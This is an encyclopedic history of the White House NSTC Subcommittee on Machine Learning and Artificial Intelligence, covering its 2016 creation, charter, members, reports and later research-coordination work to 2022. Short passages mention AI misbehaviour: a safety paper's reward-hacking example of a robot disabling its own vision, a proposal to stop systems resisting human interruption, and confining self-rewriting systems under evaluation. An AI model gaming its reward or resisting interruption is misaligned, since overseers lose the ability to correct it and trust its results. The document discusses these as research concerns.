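# The NSTC Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence: Origins and Role

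## How the subcommittee was created in 2016, and who sat on it

In May 2016 the Obama administration created the Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence within the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), a cabinet-level council in the White House. Its members were officials from some twenty US federal agencies. Their job was to follow developments in artificial intelligence (AI) and coordinate their agencies' work on it. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. The subcommittee wrote the administration's main AI policy report later in 2016, and from 2018 it worked for a more senior body, the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence.

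### The National Science and Technology Council

President Bill Clinton established the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) by executive order in November 1993 to coordinate science and technology policy across the federal government. The president formally chairs the council, and its members are cabinet secretaries, the heads of agencies with large scientific programs and some White House officials, but the president and the secretaries rarely attend. The director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, manages the council, and staff from OSTP and the agencies do the work. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the NSTC policy report that the MLAI Subcommittee wrote, even lists OSTP's director, John Holdren, as the council's chair.

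In 2016 the council had five standing committees under it, each covering a broad field: environment, homeland and national security, science, education in science and engineering, and technology. Each committee oversees subcommittees on particular subjects, along with working groups and task forces that usually have a narrower job. Under a later charter of the National Science and Technology Council, committees direct and prioritize the work of these bodies and help get their documents cleared, and committee co-chairs take recommendations on major research issues to the OSTP director for approval. Presidents rearrange the structure to suit their priorities, and by the time of that charter the council had six main committees and two special ones.

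The council has no appropriation of its own. Agencies lend it staff and pay for the projects they share, and under the later charter the committees exist to "advise and assist." An agency that joins an NSTC subcommittee therefore keeps its budget and the legal powers Congress has given it. If the Department of Transportation wants to change its rules for self-driving cars, it acts under its own statutes, regardless of what a subcommittee recommends.

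The MLAI Subcommittee was part of the Committee on Technology, which Thomas Kalil of OSTP chaired. The White House's archived web page *NSTC Committee on Technology* lists it as one of eleven sub-groups, along with bodies for nanotechnology, advanced manufacturing, data science, and Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD). NITRD is both a federal program and an NSTC subcommittee. It coordinates the computing research that agencies fund, with support from its own coordination office. In 2016 NITRD and the MLAI Subcommittee were thus on the same level, and AI research fell within the scope of both.

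### The announcement of May 2016

Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist then serving as deputy US chief technology officer in the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), announced the subcommittee on 3 May 2016. Most of the announcement, which Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016) reproduced, concerned four public workshops on AI. Felten added that an NSTC subcommittee would meet for the first time the following week. It would monitor advances in the government, in private companies and abroad, and help coordinate federal activity. Inside Privacy (2016), a law firm's blog, described it the next day as an "interagency working group," though it was formally a subcommittee. By late June, OSTP's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) referred to the subcommittee as already established.

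Felten gave several reasons for acting then. After years of slow progress, a run of breakthroughs had brought money and momentum into the field. AI could bring gains in medicine, teaching and road safety, but it also raised hard questions about jobs, safety and regulation. AI systems could behave in surprising ways, and people increasingly relied on them to advise on decisions and run machinery. These issues touched privacy, security, regulation, law and research across the government. Their breadth best explains the choice of an interagency body, since no single department was responsible for all of them.

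A year later, back at Princeton, Felten gave a somewhat different account of the origins in an interview for Princeton University's *Returning from Washington, Felten seeks dialogue between technology and policy* (2017). Felten recalled being the "quarterback" of the White House effort on AI, which included setting up the interagency group. Felten again cited laboratory advances, such as image recognition at close to human level, but added two other motives. Companies like Google and IBM were calling AI the most important subject they worked on, and public figures including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had warned that people might one day build a machine of superhuman intelligence and lose control of it.

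The May announcement had left that warning out. It described the AI of the day as confined to narrow tasks and nothing like general human intelligence. The long-term worry may well have helped get officials' attention, but the administration publicly justified the MLAI Subcommittee with more immediate concerns. It also gave the group the practical task of increasing the use of AI in government services until the end of the administration. Felten suggested pilot projects in the agencies and research on better services, especially in fields with little tradition of using technology, such as social welfare and criminal justice.

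### The charter and its seven functions

*National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 set of slides by Michael Garris, one of the co-chairs, lists the charter as running from 6 May 2016 to 31 July 2017. The charter began three days after the announcement, before the planned first meeting, and ended six months into the next presidency.

No readable public copy of the charter is known. The archived Committee on Technology page still shows a link marked "Charter" beside the MLAI Subcommittee's name, so the White House must once have posted it. The surviving account is Garris's summary, which condenses the charter into seven functions of a line or two each. These functions involve advising, coordinating, monitoring and publishing.

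Two of the MLAI Subcommittee's functions were mainly advisory. It was to advise the Committee on Technology, the NSTC and the Executive Office of the President (the White House offices as a whole) on federal AI efforts, and to support NITRD in coordinating federally funded research. Advice went up one level at a time. When the subcommittee finished its policy report in 2016, the Committee on Technology reviewed the text and concurred with it. NITRD continued to lead the research coordination, but the two bodies shared people. Garris, for example, also sat on the AI task force that NITRD formed that year.

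Three functions were about coordination. One was to coordinate how agencies used AI in their own operations. This meant sharing experience and good practice, and perhaps helping one another with the kind of pilot project that Felten had described. Garris singled out social service agencies as a case where such help could matter. They affect many people and hold a lot of data, but they have small research budgets and little technical expertise.

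The charter's broadest coordinating function was to "facilitate" work across agencies on science and technology policy, research, testing, standards, education, training, privacy and outreach. Under this weak wording, the MLAI Subcommittee could bring together the responsible offices, such as the standards institute and the agencies that needed a way to test their systems, but each office still decided what it would do.

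The remaining coordinating function was to "ensure" that AI formed part of federal efforts to make the scientific and technical workforce more diverse, which is stronger wording than the other coordinating functions used. But the NSTC had a separate committee for science education, and the agencies ran the programs. The MLAI Subcommittee could press the agencies to include AI but could not compel them.

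By 2017 Garris was also presenting a research agenda for the group. It included carrying out the recommendations of the government's new AI research plan and working with the federal bodies that coordinate cybersecurity, privacy, robotics and high-performance computing. The slides list these as topics and examples and include no completed projects, so they are better evidence of the group's plans than of its results.

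Under its charter, the MLAI Subcommittee's monitoring duty was to tell federal officials how agencies were using AI, as far as that was unclassified, and what companies were developing and practicing. The National Science and Technology Council's October 2016 account of the group described a more active role, in which members would follow the state of the art at home and abroad and watch for important technical milestones. Because the reporting was for officials inside the government, a briefing could satisfy the charter without becoming public, which may be one reason so little record of this work remains.

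Only one of the seven functions in Garris's summary of the charter called for a publication, a strategic plan for unclassified AI research and development, which the MLAI Subcommittee was to produce in consultation with NITRD. By Garris's account, NITRD's task force drafted the plan instead, and the MLAI Subcommittee drafted the policy report, which the functions do not mention by name.

### Members and leaders

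In October 2016 the National Science and Technology Council listed 20 departments and agencies as members. Twelve were cabinet departments: Commerce, Defense, Education, Energy, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Labor, State, Transportation, Treasury and Veterans Affairs. The other eight were

- the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic research in computing;
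- the space agency NASA;
- the General Services Administration, which handles buildings and purchasing for other agencies;
- the Social Security Administration;
- the US Agency for International Development;
- the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

Seven White House offices also had seats: OSTP, the Office of Management and Budget, the Council of Economic Advisers, the Domestic Policy Council, the National Economic Council, the National Security Council and the Office of the Vice President.

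The MLAI Subcommittee included the State Department, Veterans Affairs, Social Security, General Services, the international development agency, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence, none of which is on the White House's list for the parent Committee on Technology. It also had more White House offices than the three on that list. Agriculture, Interior and the Environmental Protection Agency sat on the parent committee but not on the subcommittee. The additions lean toward agencies that deliver services or deal with foreign affairs and intelligence, which fits a body whose brief covered the use and consequences of AI as much as research. The three intelligence members are a little surprising, since the charter twice limits the subcommittee's functions to unclassified matters. They could still learn from the civilian agencies and follow the private sector with them, which may be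 why they were included.

The NSTC named the agencies on the subcommittee but, apart from three officers, not the people they sent. Felten was co-chair for OSTP. Garris was co-chair for the Commerce Department and a senior scientist at its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements, tests and technical standards. By 2017, Garris had worked at NIST for 31 years on image processing, pattern recognition and biometrics, according to insideHPC's *The AI Initiative at NIST* (2017). Terah Lyons, a policy advisor to the US chief technology officer, was the executive secretary and the contact for the public's comments on AI in the summer of 2016. Lyons's White House work covered AI, robotics and intelligent transportation, according to *Terah Lyons*, a profile from the Washington think tank CNAS.

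Felten had left the White House by the spring of 2017. In the 2017 slides, Garris is still co-chair, now with Daniel Oates, a foreign affairs officer at the State Department. The slides also list OSTP as a co-chair, but they include no name for its representative and give no reason for State's new role. The list of agencies is the same as in 2016 except that NASA is missing, leaving 19. The omission may be a mistake, since a NASA scientist served on NITRD's AI task force and NASA appears as a member again in later years.

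### After July 2017

There is no known public record that the charter was renewed around 31 July 2017, when it was due to expire. Such end dates were probably routine. The charter of SWORM, the NSTC's subcommittee on space weather, was due to end in March 2017, but the co-chairs of its parent committee could extend it. If the same rule applied to the MLAI Subcommittee, a short decision within the Committee on Technology would have been enough to extend its charter.

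People continued to refer to the group as if it existed. In October 2017, insideHPC described Garris in the present tense as the group's co-chair. In *Digital Decision-Making*, written testimony for a Senate hearing two months later, Felten (2017) recommended the MLAI Subcommittee as a possible "focal point" for coordination between agencies. Neither is strong evidence that the subcommittee still existed, because speakers' biographies are often out of date and Felten was no longer in the government.

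NITRD described the MLAI Subcommittee as "recently reconstituted" in its notice of a decision taken on 27 June 2018. The phrase suggests that the group had lapsed and officials then revived it, though they may instead have renewed it on paper and then changed its members. Either way, the NSTC's later charter extended the subcommittee to 31 December 2021 and again placed it under the Committee on Technology. By then Agriculture and Interior had joined, and Labor, Treasury, Transportation and the CIA were no longer listed.

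## The October 2016 reports and the tasks they gave the subcommittee

The MLAI Subcommittee's first large task was a policy report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Members drafted it between May and September 2016, according to Garris. The White House released it on 12 October, after the Committee on Technology had reviewed it. The report has 23 recommendations, three of which assigned tasks to the subcommittee.

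### The workshops and the request for information

While the subcommittee was drafting, OSTP handled public engagement. It had announced four workshops in May but held five, according to the National Science and Technology Council.

| Date (2016) | Place | Subject | Co-hosts with OSTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Seattle | Law and governance | National Economic Council, University of Washington |
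| 7 June | Washington, DC | AI for social good | Association for the Advancement of AI, Computing Community Consortium |
| 23 June | Palo Alto | Emerging topics and benefits to society | Stanford University |
| 28 June | Pittsburgh | Safety and control | Carnegie Mellon University |
| 7 July | New York | Social and economic effects | National Economic Council, New York University |

More than 2,000 people attended the workshops in person, and over 3,500 watched the Washington workshop online. *The White House Considers the Future of AI* (Conn, 2016) describes the first two workshops for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In Seattle, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that there was plenty of time to deal with general AI, meaning a system that can match people across all mental tasks. He wanted the government to work on jobs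 and privacy first. In Washington, two White House officials discussed the problems that biased programs were causing them in criminal justice. Another speaker, Tom Dietterich, explained that some of the bias arises because police patrol where they expect to find criminals, which skews their data.

OSTP also asked for written comments in June and had received 161 by the 22 July deadline. They came from individuals, academics, nonprofits and companies. Felten and Lyons (2016) announced the publication of the comments on 6 September.

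The commenters disagreed sharply about long-term risk, as shown by the excerpts in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make very advanced AI safe. Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute proposed four research topics, including how to stop a system from resisting human interruption. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI misunderstood the technology.

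Commenters agreed more about regulation. Most thought broad regulation of AI would be unwise for now. Even MIRI's Nate Soares, who took the long-term danger seriously, advised against it and asked for technical research instead.

### Regulation, fairness and safety in the policy report

The subcommittee recommended that agencies start from the rules they already had for a product, such as a car, and did not propose a general AI law or a new regulator. An agency should ask which risks AI would add and which it would reduce, and then whether existing rules covered them. Where a new rule would raise costs or slow down useful products, officials should look for ways to lower the burden without making the product less safe or the market less fair.

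The main example was the Department of Transportation. Since August 2016 its rules had let licensed operators fly drones under 55 pounds by day, at up to 400 feet and within sight. The department planned to relax these limits as it gathered evidence of safe operation.

Evidence was harder to get for self-driving cars. The US has roughly one road death for every 100 million miles driven, so a car that matches human drivers must handle many rare situations, such as having to cross a double yellow line to avoid an accident. A machine learning system is more likely to handle such a case correctly if its training data includes a similar one, but the car industry had no common system for reporting near misses. The subcommittee therefore recommended that the department work with industry on sharing data. It also wanted agencies to involve senior technical experts when writing rules.

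The subcommittee's concerns about fairness were mostly about AI that helps people make decisions about other people, for example in bail hearings, parole and hiring. It stressed that bias can arise without bad intent, and it borrowed an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt in which a website trains a program to detect false names. The program may learn that a unique first name is suspicious, because people who invent names often choose fanciful ones. It will then wrongly flag many members of a small ethnic group with distinctive names, even if the training data represents the population accurately.

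Testing was the main remedy proposed. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, told the Pittsburgh workshop that the most effective method was to list possible bad outcomes and write specialized tests for them. The subcommittee recommended that agencies take "extra care" to check that systems used for important decisions about individuals are effective and fair. It also asked agencies to review the terms of federal grants that states and cities use to buy such systems.

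For safety, the subcommittee drew on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues had released in June 2016. Amodei also spoke at the Pittsburgh workshop. The policy report quotes the paper's five problems at length, all of them illustrated with a cleaning robot:

- Avoiding negative side effects: the robot should not knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
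- Avoiding reward hacking: a robot that earns its reward when it sees no mess might disable its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should treat a stray phone differently from a candy wrapper, without having to ask someone every time.
- Safe exploration: the robot can experiment with ways of mopping, but it should never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Robustness to distributional shift: habits that the robot learned on a factory floor may be dangerous in an office.

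The subcommittee proposed making AI more like the engineering of aircraft, bridges and power plants, where practitioners have established ways to test designs and manage risk. The Association for the Advancement of AI had suggested much the same in its written comments and also asked for research funding. The subcommittee's recommendation on safety engineering includes no funding and is addressed only to professionals and their societies.

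The report also gives the Committee on Technology's view that concerns about machines more intelligent than people "should have little impact on current policy." The committee argued that the government should adopt almost the same policies in the near term whether or not the concerns were justified, because work on current security, privacy and safety problems would also prepare it for later ones. The committee did favor some research on the longer term. But it gave little support for its claim that the policies would be almost the same. If general AI were close, a government might want limits on its development that the problems of 2016 would not have justified.

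### The two companion reports

The subcommittee as a whole developed the policy report, though MIRI and Cath and colleagues at Oxford described it as OSTP's. OSTP led the public outreach and co-chaired the subcommittee. Other groups wrote the two accompanying reports.

On 15 June 2016 the MLAI Subcommittee directed NITRD to produce the Strategic Plan for federally funded AI research, and NITRD formed its AI task force to do so. The co-chairs were Lynne Parker, a division director at the National Science Foundation, and Jason Matheny, the director of IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies. The subcommittee asked them to set clear priorities, focusing on research that companies were unlikely to pay for and on the supply of researchers. The task force used the public comments as well as data that the Office of Management and Budget had collected from agencies.

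The result was the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016). It has seven strategies:

1. Make long-term investments in AI research.
2. Develop effective methods for people and AI systems to work together.
3. Understand and address the ethical, legal and social implications of AI.
4. Ensure that AI systems are safe and secure.
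5. Develop shared public datasets and environments for training and testing.
6. Measure and evaluate AI through standards and benchmarks.
7. Better understand what workforce AI research needs.

The plan did not set research agendas for individual agencies, which together had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015.

The task force covered long-term safety in more detail than the subcommittee did. It called for research on systems that might one day rewrite their own software, including how to confine them during evaluation and how a system could infer what its users value. This fit the policy report's advice to study distant risks without basing policy on them.

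The third report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, appeared in December 2016. The subcommittee had left the economic questions to a separate White House working group and recommended a report by the end of the year. Garris credits the report to OSTP. *Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'* (Cath, Wachter and colleagues, 2017) also credits staff from the Council of Economic Advisers, the Domestic Policy Council, the National Economic Council and the Office of Management and Budget. The report proposed investing in AI, training people for future jobs and helping workers through the transition.

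### A community of practice and a workforce study

In recommendation 4, the subcommittee gave itself the job of developing a "community of practice," a network in which AI practitioners from different agencies could share what they had learned. Two weeks later the General Services Administration (GSA), a subcommittee member, launched a similar effort, the Artificial Intelligence for Citizen Services Community. GSA (2016) announced on 26 October that the community would let agencies test new tools together and share best practices. By the end of November the organizers were preparing a joint workshop on AI and virtual reality for managers from more than 50 agencies, according to *Sharing Public Service Visions for Virtual Reality and Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

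Neither Nextgov's *GSA Organizing New Artificial Intelligence Group* (2016) nor GSA's announcement mentioned the subcommittee, though the timing suggests a connection and Nextgov called the group a community of practice. GSA instead cited strong demand from agencies after an earlier workshop. The group's focus on public services such as chatbots and voice assistants was also narrower than the recommendation.

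In 2019, GSA and the federal chief information officer launched a broader network, a government-wide AI Community of Practice whose subjects included machine learning, robotics and language processing. The announcement, *GSA Launches Artificial Intelligence Community of Practice* (Babitch, 2019), cited Executive Order 13859, President Trump's AI order of that February, and did not mention the 2016 report. The network was still active in late 2025, when GSA advertised a meeting for 11 December. Agencies therefore got roughly what recommendation 4 described, but GSA seems to deserve most of the credit.

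Recommendation 14 called for the subcommittee, NITRD and the NSTC's committee on science education to start a study of the AI workforce. The study was meant to find ways to increase the size, quality and diversity of the workforce, from researchers to ordinary users. Diversity was a particular concern. Women made up 18 percent of computer science graduates, down from 37 percent in 1984, and under 14 percent of participants at a leading AI conference in 2015. The Strategic Plan also recommended a national workforce study.

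The three bodies do not appear to have published such a study. Seven years later, the White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* still listed better understanding workforce needs as a strategy, though this is weak evidence because a changing field needs new studies anyway. Researchers at CSET, a policy center at Georgetown University, also had to compile their own catalog of AI courses, camps, scholarships and federal programs by hand, which suggests that they had no complete government inventory to work from. An internal study could still exist.

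### Monitoring AI milestones

Recommendation 10 built on the monitoring duty in the subcommittee's charter. The subcommittee was to report regularly to senior administration leaders, especially about milestones, update the list of milestones as expert opinion changed, and consider reporting to the public "when appropriate." Related recommendations were that the government should watch for milestones in other countries and that companies should say when they expected to reach one. The subcommittee noted that monitoring would become harder if competition made commercial laboratories more secretive.

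A good milestone could give officials some warning without requiring anyone to predict the year, and such predictions have a poor record. The subcommittee cited one review in which technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely more accurate than coin flips. Another review covered 95 AI predictions made between 1950 and 2012, and most of those forecasters expected general AI within 20 years of their prediction.

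At the workshops and related meetings, officials asked researchers which developments would show that general AI was approaching. Some expected it to come from systems that could do broader and less structured tasks. One example was a robot that could do all routine housecleaning as well as a person. Others thought an important sign would be a single method that could do the work of several, since AI in 2016 used separate techniques for different applications.

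Other researchers expected progress to come from solving specific technical problems. They most often named transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned from one task to new ones. For example, a model trained to translate English into Spanish might learn to translate Chinese into French, or even to write Russian poetry, much more quickly.

None of these milestones came with a test or a threshold, such as how many applications a unified method must cover or how quickly a model must learn its new task. Unless someone set these, two officials could disagree about whether the same system had reached a milestone.

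In the policy report's cover letter, OSTP director John Holdren and US chief technology officer Megan Smith called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed broad human intelligence in the next 20 years. The Committee on Technology likewise expected general AI to be at least decades away. These forecasts fit poorly with a survey of AI researchers that the report cites. Half the respondents thought general AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040, four years after the 20-year period ends. The subcommittee did warn that the survey's predictions were highly uncertain.

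By 2026, a single language model can translate Chinese into French, write Russian poetry and program a computer. That meets the transfer learning example and is substantial progress toward unified methods. Housecleaning is a separate test because it also takes physical skill. The 20-year forecast runs until 2036 and could still prove right, but its "very unlikely" looks overconfident after ten years of this progress.

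It is hard to tell whether the subcommittee carried out recommendation 10, because private briefings would have satisfied it. In the 2017 slides, Garris repeats the idea of watching for milestones but gives no updated list of them. Monitoring is also missing from the slide on the subcommittee's plans for coordinating research.

President Obama supported the idea. In a *Wired* interview around the time of the report, he said that general AI was still a fairly long way off but that there was "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show it was approaching.

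### Reactions in 2016 and 2017

MIRI called the policy report "very promising" and its advice on general AI reasonable, although the Committee on Technology put little weight on superhuman AI. MIRI had asked for research and opposed broad regulation, and the administration agreed with it on both. MIRI also hoped that attention from the White House would lead to a deeper discussion among researchers.

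Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016), published two days after the release, was less favorable. It commented that most of the bigger questions had been "punted to future legislators" and described the decision not to push for broad regulation as the most important news for researchers.

Crawford and Calo (2016), who had helped organize the workshops, published a critique in *Nature* the same week. They argued that fears about the distant future were distracting researchers from systems already used in hospitals and courtrooms, and that there was no agreed method for assessing the lasting effects of those systems on people. One of their examples was a program that predicted which patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It recommended sending people with asthma home, although they were at high risk. The hospital had always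 sent such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the training records as needing further care.

Crawford and Calo were mainly criticizing the research field, and the subcommittee had written a good deal about present-day harms. Still, part of their criticism applies to its report. They wanted researchers to study the institutions around a system and ask whether anyone should build it at all, while the subcommittee mostly considered how to test a system that an agency had already decided to use.

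Cath and colleagues compared the report with those issued at about the same time by committees of the European Parliament and the British House of Commons. They praised the American report's attention to workforce diversity but thought that all three lacked an overall political vision of what AI should do for society. They also objected that the American report relied on transparency to solve many ethical problems without recommending specific ways to achieve it. The second objection is stronger, because the subcommittee could at least have suggested which tests or disclosures would count as "extra care."

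## Working for the Select Committee, 2018 to 2022

In May 2018 the Trump administration created a more senior AI body within the NSTC, the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The MLAI Subcommittee became its working arm the following month. In 2016 the subcommittee had written about regulation, fairness and long-term risk as well as research. From 2018 to 2022, its known work was mostly about planning federal research, coordinating technical standards and getting scientists enough computing power.

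### The Select Committee's charter and members

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's deputy assistant for technology policy, announced the Select Committee at a White House summit on AI and American industry. He said it would consist of "the most senior R&D officials across the federal government," according to Nextgov's *White House Announces Select Committee of Federal AI Experts* (2018). They would align their agencies' research priorities and coordinate AI spending better.

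Under the charter from the National Science and Technology Council, three agencies chair the committee: OSTP, the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency. The other members are the under secretaries responsible for standards at Commerce, research at Defense and science at Energy, the director of IARPA, and officials from the National Security Council and the Office of Management and Budget. Jason Matheny, who had co-chaired the task force behind the 2016 Strategic Plan, was still IARPA's director in 2018.

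The committee's main functions were to plan and coordinate AI research, advise on priorities, encourage partnerships with universities and companies, and give outside researchers more access to federal data and computers. The charter also mentioned "significant national and international policy matters," but none of the listed functions covered regulation, privacy or fairness. The Departments of Labor, Justice, Education and Transportation, all members of the MLAI Subcommittee in 2016, had no seat unless the co-chairs added them.

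An under secretary can commit a department's staff and money more easily than the officials who usually attend NSTC subcommittees, which could partly make up for the council's lack of a budget and legal powers. But such senior people meet rarely. The Select Committee first met in June 2018 and next met five months later, so it needed others to do the work between meetings.

### An existing subcommittee with a new job

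The MLAI Subcommittee dated from 2016, but two news articles described it as newer. Defense One's *Here’s What the White House’s AI Committee Will Focus On* reported that the Select Committee "established" the subcommittee at its first meeting as its operations and implementation arm. The article also said the meeting established the NITRD Subcommittee, which already existed in 2016. A year later, MeriTalk's *National AI R&D Plan Update Introduces New Focus on Public-Private Collabs* (2019) listed the MLAI Subcommittee among the groups that the NSTC had created since the 2016 plan.

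OSTP and the Select Committee approved a new group within NITRD, the AI Interagency Working Group, on 27 June. The MLAI Subcommittee already existed, so NITRD's word "reconstituted" describes it more accurately than "established." Officials rechartered the subcommittee at some point, but the date is not publicly known.

By November 2020 the subcommittee reported to both the Select Committee and its earlier parent committee, the Committee on Technology, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Recommendations for Leveraging Cloud Computing Resources for Federally Funded Artificial Intelligence Research* (2020). Shared leadership made conflicting instructions less likely. Kratsios co-chaired both committees, according to an archived White House page from late in Trump's first term. The other two co-chairs of the Committee on Technology, Walter Copan of NIST and Paul Dabbar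 of the Energy Department, were members of the Select Committee.

Four agencies now led the MLAI Subcommittee:

| Agency | June 2018 | November 2020 | July 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSTP | Jim Kurose | Lynne Parker | Lynne Parker |
| National Science Foundation | Erwin Gianchandani | Erwin Gianchandani | Erwin Gianchandani |
| NIST | Charles Romine | Charles Romine | Elham Tabassi |
| Energy Department | Stephen Binkley | Stephen Binkley | Stephen Binkley |

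Kurose was OSTP's assistant director for AI. Parker, who had co-chaired the 2016 task force with Matheny, was deputy US chief technology officer by 2020. At the science foundation, Gianchandani helped run the computing directorate and later led the directorate for technology and partnerships. Romine directed NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, and Tabassi was the laboratory's chief of staff. Binkley was a senior official in the Energy Department's Office of Science, which funds research and large scientific facilities.

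The State Department, which had supplied a co-chair in 2017, no longer helped lead the subcommittee. Nearly all the new co-chairs managed research programs or laboratories, which suggests that the administration mainly wanted the subcommittee to organize research. The departure of Labor, Treasury and Transportation from the membership also suggests this. But the subcommittee kept some policy work. In the 2019 update of the Strategic Plan, the National Science and Technology Council made it responsible for policy issues in research, testing, standards, education and outreach. The update did not name privacy, which was on a similar list in the 2016 charter, although the words "related areas" could cover it.

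The subcommittee created the role of US Government AI Standards Coordinator and chose Tabassi for it, according to NIST's *A Report to Congress*, dated March 2022. The coordinator was to collect and share agencies' needs and plans for AI standards. As part of this work, a new group of agency experts began coordinating standards activities in April 2021, under the charter of an existing committee on standards policy. Tabassi also sent agencies a questionnaire, and nearly all of them replied that AI was relevant to their work. Few took much part in writing standards, though, and some wanted to do more but lacked the resources.

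### Who did what in the 2019 Strategic Plan

The 2019 update describes three levels of work. The Select Committee provided leadership and strategic direction. The MLAI Subcommittee, made up of "agency AI leaders and administrators," carried out the committee's assignments and was responsible for creating and maintaining the Strategic Plan. The AI Interagency Working Group brought in research managers and technical experts, coordinated agencies' research programs and reported how much the government spent on AI research.

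The working group also had two parent subcommittees, NITRD and MLAI. In 2018, NITRD announced the group's first co-chairs, Henry Kautz of the National Science Foundation and Jeff Alstott of IARPA. The group was in some ways a permanent version of the 2016 task force, whose co-chairs had come from the same two agencies. The 2016 plan had recommended such a body.

The administration told the Select Committee in August 2018 to update the plan. The update began on 26 September, when the NITRD coordination office published the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research* (2018). The request asked the public whether the plan needed revising and how to improve it. Respondents had a month to reply and could write up to ten pages. The Select Committee would consider the replies in consultation with the MLAI Subcommittee and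 the working group.

The request also partly addressed a complaint about secrecy. In August, the privacy group EPIC (2018) had criticized the Select Committee for holding its first meeting in private and OSTP for having no plan for public participation. EPIC and several scientific societies had petitioned OSTP to ask for comments on AI policy. The September request covered only the research plan, but EPIC responded to it.

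NITRD's *AI RFI Responses 2018* lists 46 responses, compared with 161 to OSTP's broader request in 2016. Companies such as Microsoft, IBM and NVIDIA replied, as did OpenAI, universities, and medical and scientific societies. Agencies that did AI research made separate assessments.

The Select Committee discussed a summary of the responses at its second meeting on 30 November. It also gave "tasking guidance" to the MLAI Subcommittee and the working group, according to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Update from the National Science and Technology Council Select Committee* (2018). The working group was to draft the new plan and work out how to track its implementation. Although the subcommittee was formally responsible for the plan, the drafting went to a group within NITRD, as it had in 2016. All three bodies reviewed the public input, but there is no public account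 of what, if anything, the subcommittee changed in the draft.

The Select Committee issued the update on 21 June 2019, almost seven months after the meeting. No one had asked to drop any of the seven strategies, so the NSTC reprinted the 2016 text with minor edits and added a box of new material at the start of each strategy. The plan therefore kept its section on long-term AI safety and its goal of general-purpose AI.

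The new material put more weight on trustworthy AI, technical standards and the future of work, and gave examples of recent agency programs. The largest change was an eighth strategy, on government partnerships with companies, universities and allied countries. Many respondents had asked for closer work with companies because private AI research was growing fast.

The NSTC also limited the update to research priorities and said it did not recommend any policy or regulation. Unlike in 2016, no policy report accompanied the plan. Under Executive Order 13859, which Trump had signed in February, the Office of Management and Budget wrote the guidance on regulating AI, in coordination with several White House offices.

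### The cloud computing assignment

The White House's *Executive Order 13859* (2019) made AI a research priority across the government and put the Select Committee in charge of coordinating the effort, which Trump called the American AI Initiative. The order does not mention the MLAI Subcommittee, but the Select Committee passed assignments on to it, including one about cloud computing, in which users rent computers and storage from a company over the internet.

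Training AI models can take a lot of computing power. Many federally funded researchers used government supercomputers, such as the Energy Department's Summit, or university machines paid for by the National Science Foundation. Renting from a cloud company is faster than buying and installing machines, and the company keeps the hardware up to date. Trump's order therefore gave the Select Committee 180 days to recommend, together with GSA, how to make the cloud easier to use in federally funded AI research.

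The cloud report was due on 10 August 2019 but is dated 17 November 2020, about 15 months later. NIST had the same 180 days to write a plan for AI standards and finished a day early. Some of the cloud report's delay may have come from needing officials at several agencies to agree, whereas NIST alone was in charge of the standards plan.

The Select Committee issued the cloud report, but the two bodies led the work together, and Parker and Gianchandani were among its eight writers. Much of the follow-up fell to the subcommittee that they co-chaired:

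| Recommendation | Task for the MLAI Subcommittee | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Run pilot projects on commercial clouds | Help coordinate the pilots and report on them to the Select Committee | Yearly from 11 February 2019 |
| Teach researchers to use the cloud | Form a task force on skills and training, which would publish a report | 90 days to form it, 180 days for the report |
| Make it easier to sign in to different clouds | Form a task force on identity management | 90 days |
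| Let AI software run on any company's cloud | Form a task force to publish best practices | 90 days |

The yearly reports had an odd starting date, because the first anniversary of the order had passed nine months before publication. At least seven agencies, including NASA, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the weather and ocean agency NOAA, were running pilots or similar projects by then.

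The recommendation on signing in dealt with cases such as a medical researcher who may need data from several sources, each with its own rules on who can see it. The writers suggested a system in which someone proves their identity once and receives a digital token, which they can use to request access elsewhere. Each source would still check that the person had permission for the particular data requested. For moving software, the writers mentioned containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run on different companies' machines.

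The subcommittee was also supposed to plan an evaluation of whether federal spending on commercial clouds was advancing AI research. The evaluation would cover the resources available, how people used them, new scientific results, and any savings compared with using agencies' own machines. The findings would help the government decide whether to build a "National Research Cloud," a shared computing service for AI researchers.

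### Meetings with the cloud companies

In 2021 the subcommittee gathered information on the agencies' experience so far. It also worked with Internet2, a nonprofit that helps universities and other research organizations with shared technology. Internet2 hosted three meetings in August and September between about ten federal agencies and the four largest cloud providers, Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They discussed costs, technology, training and the websites researchers use to reach cloud services.

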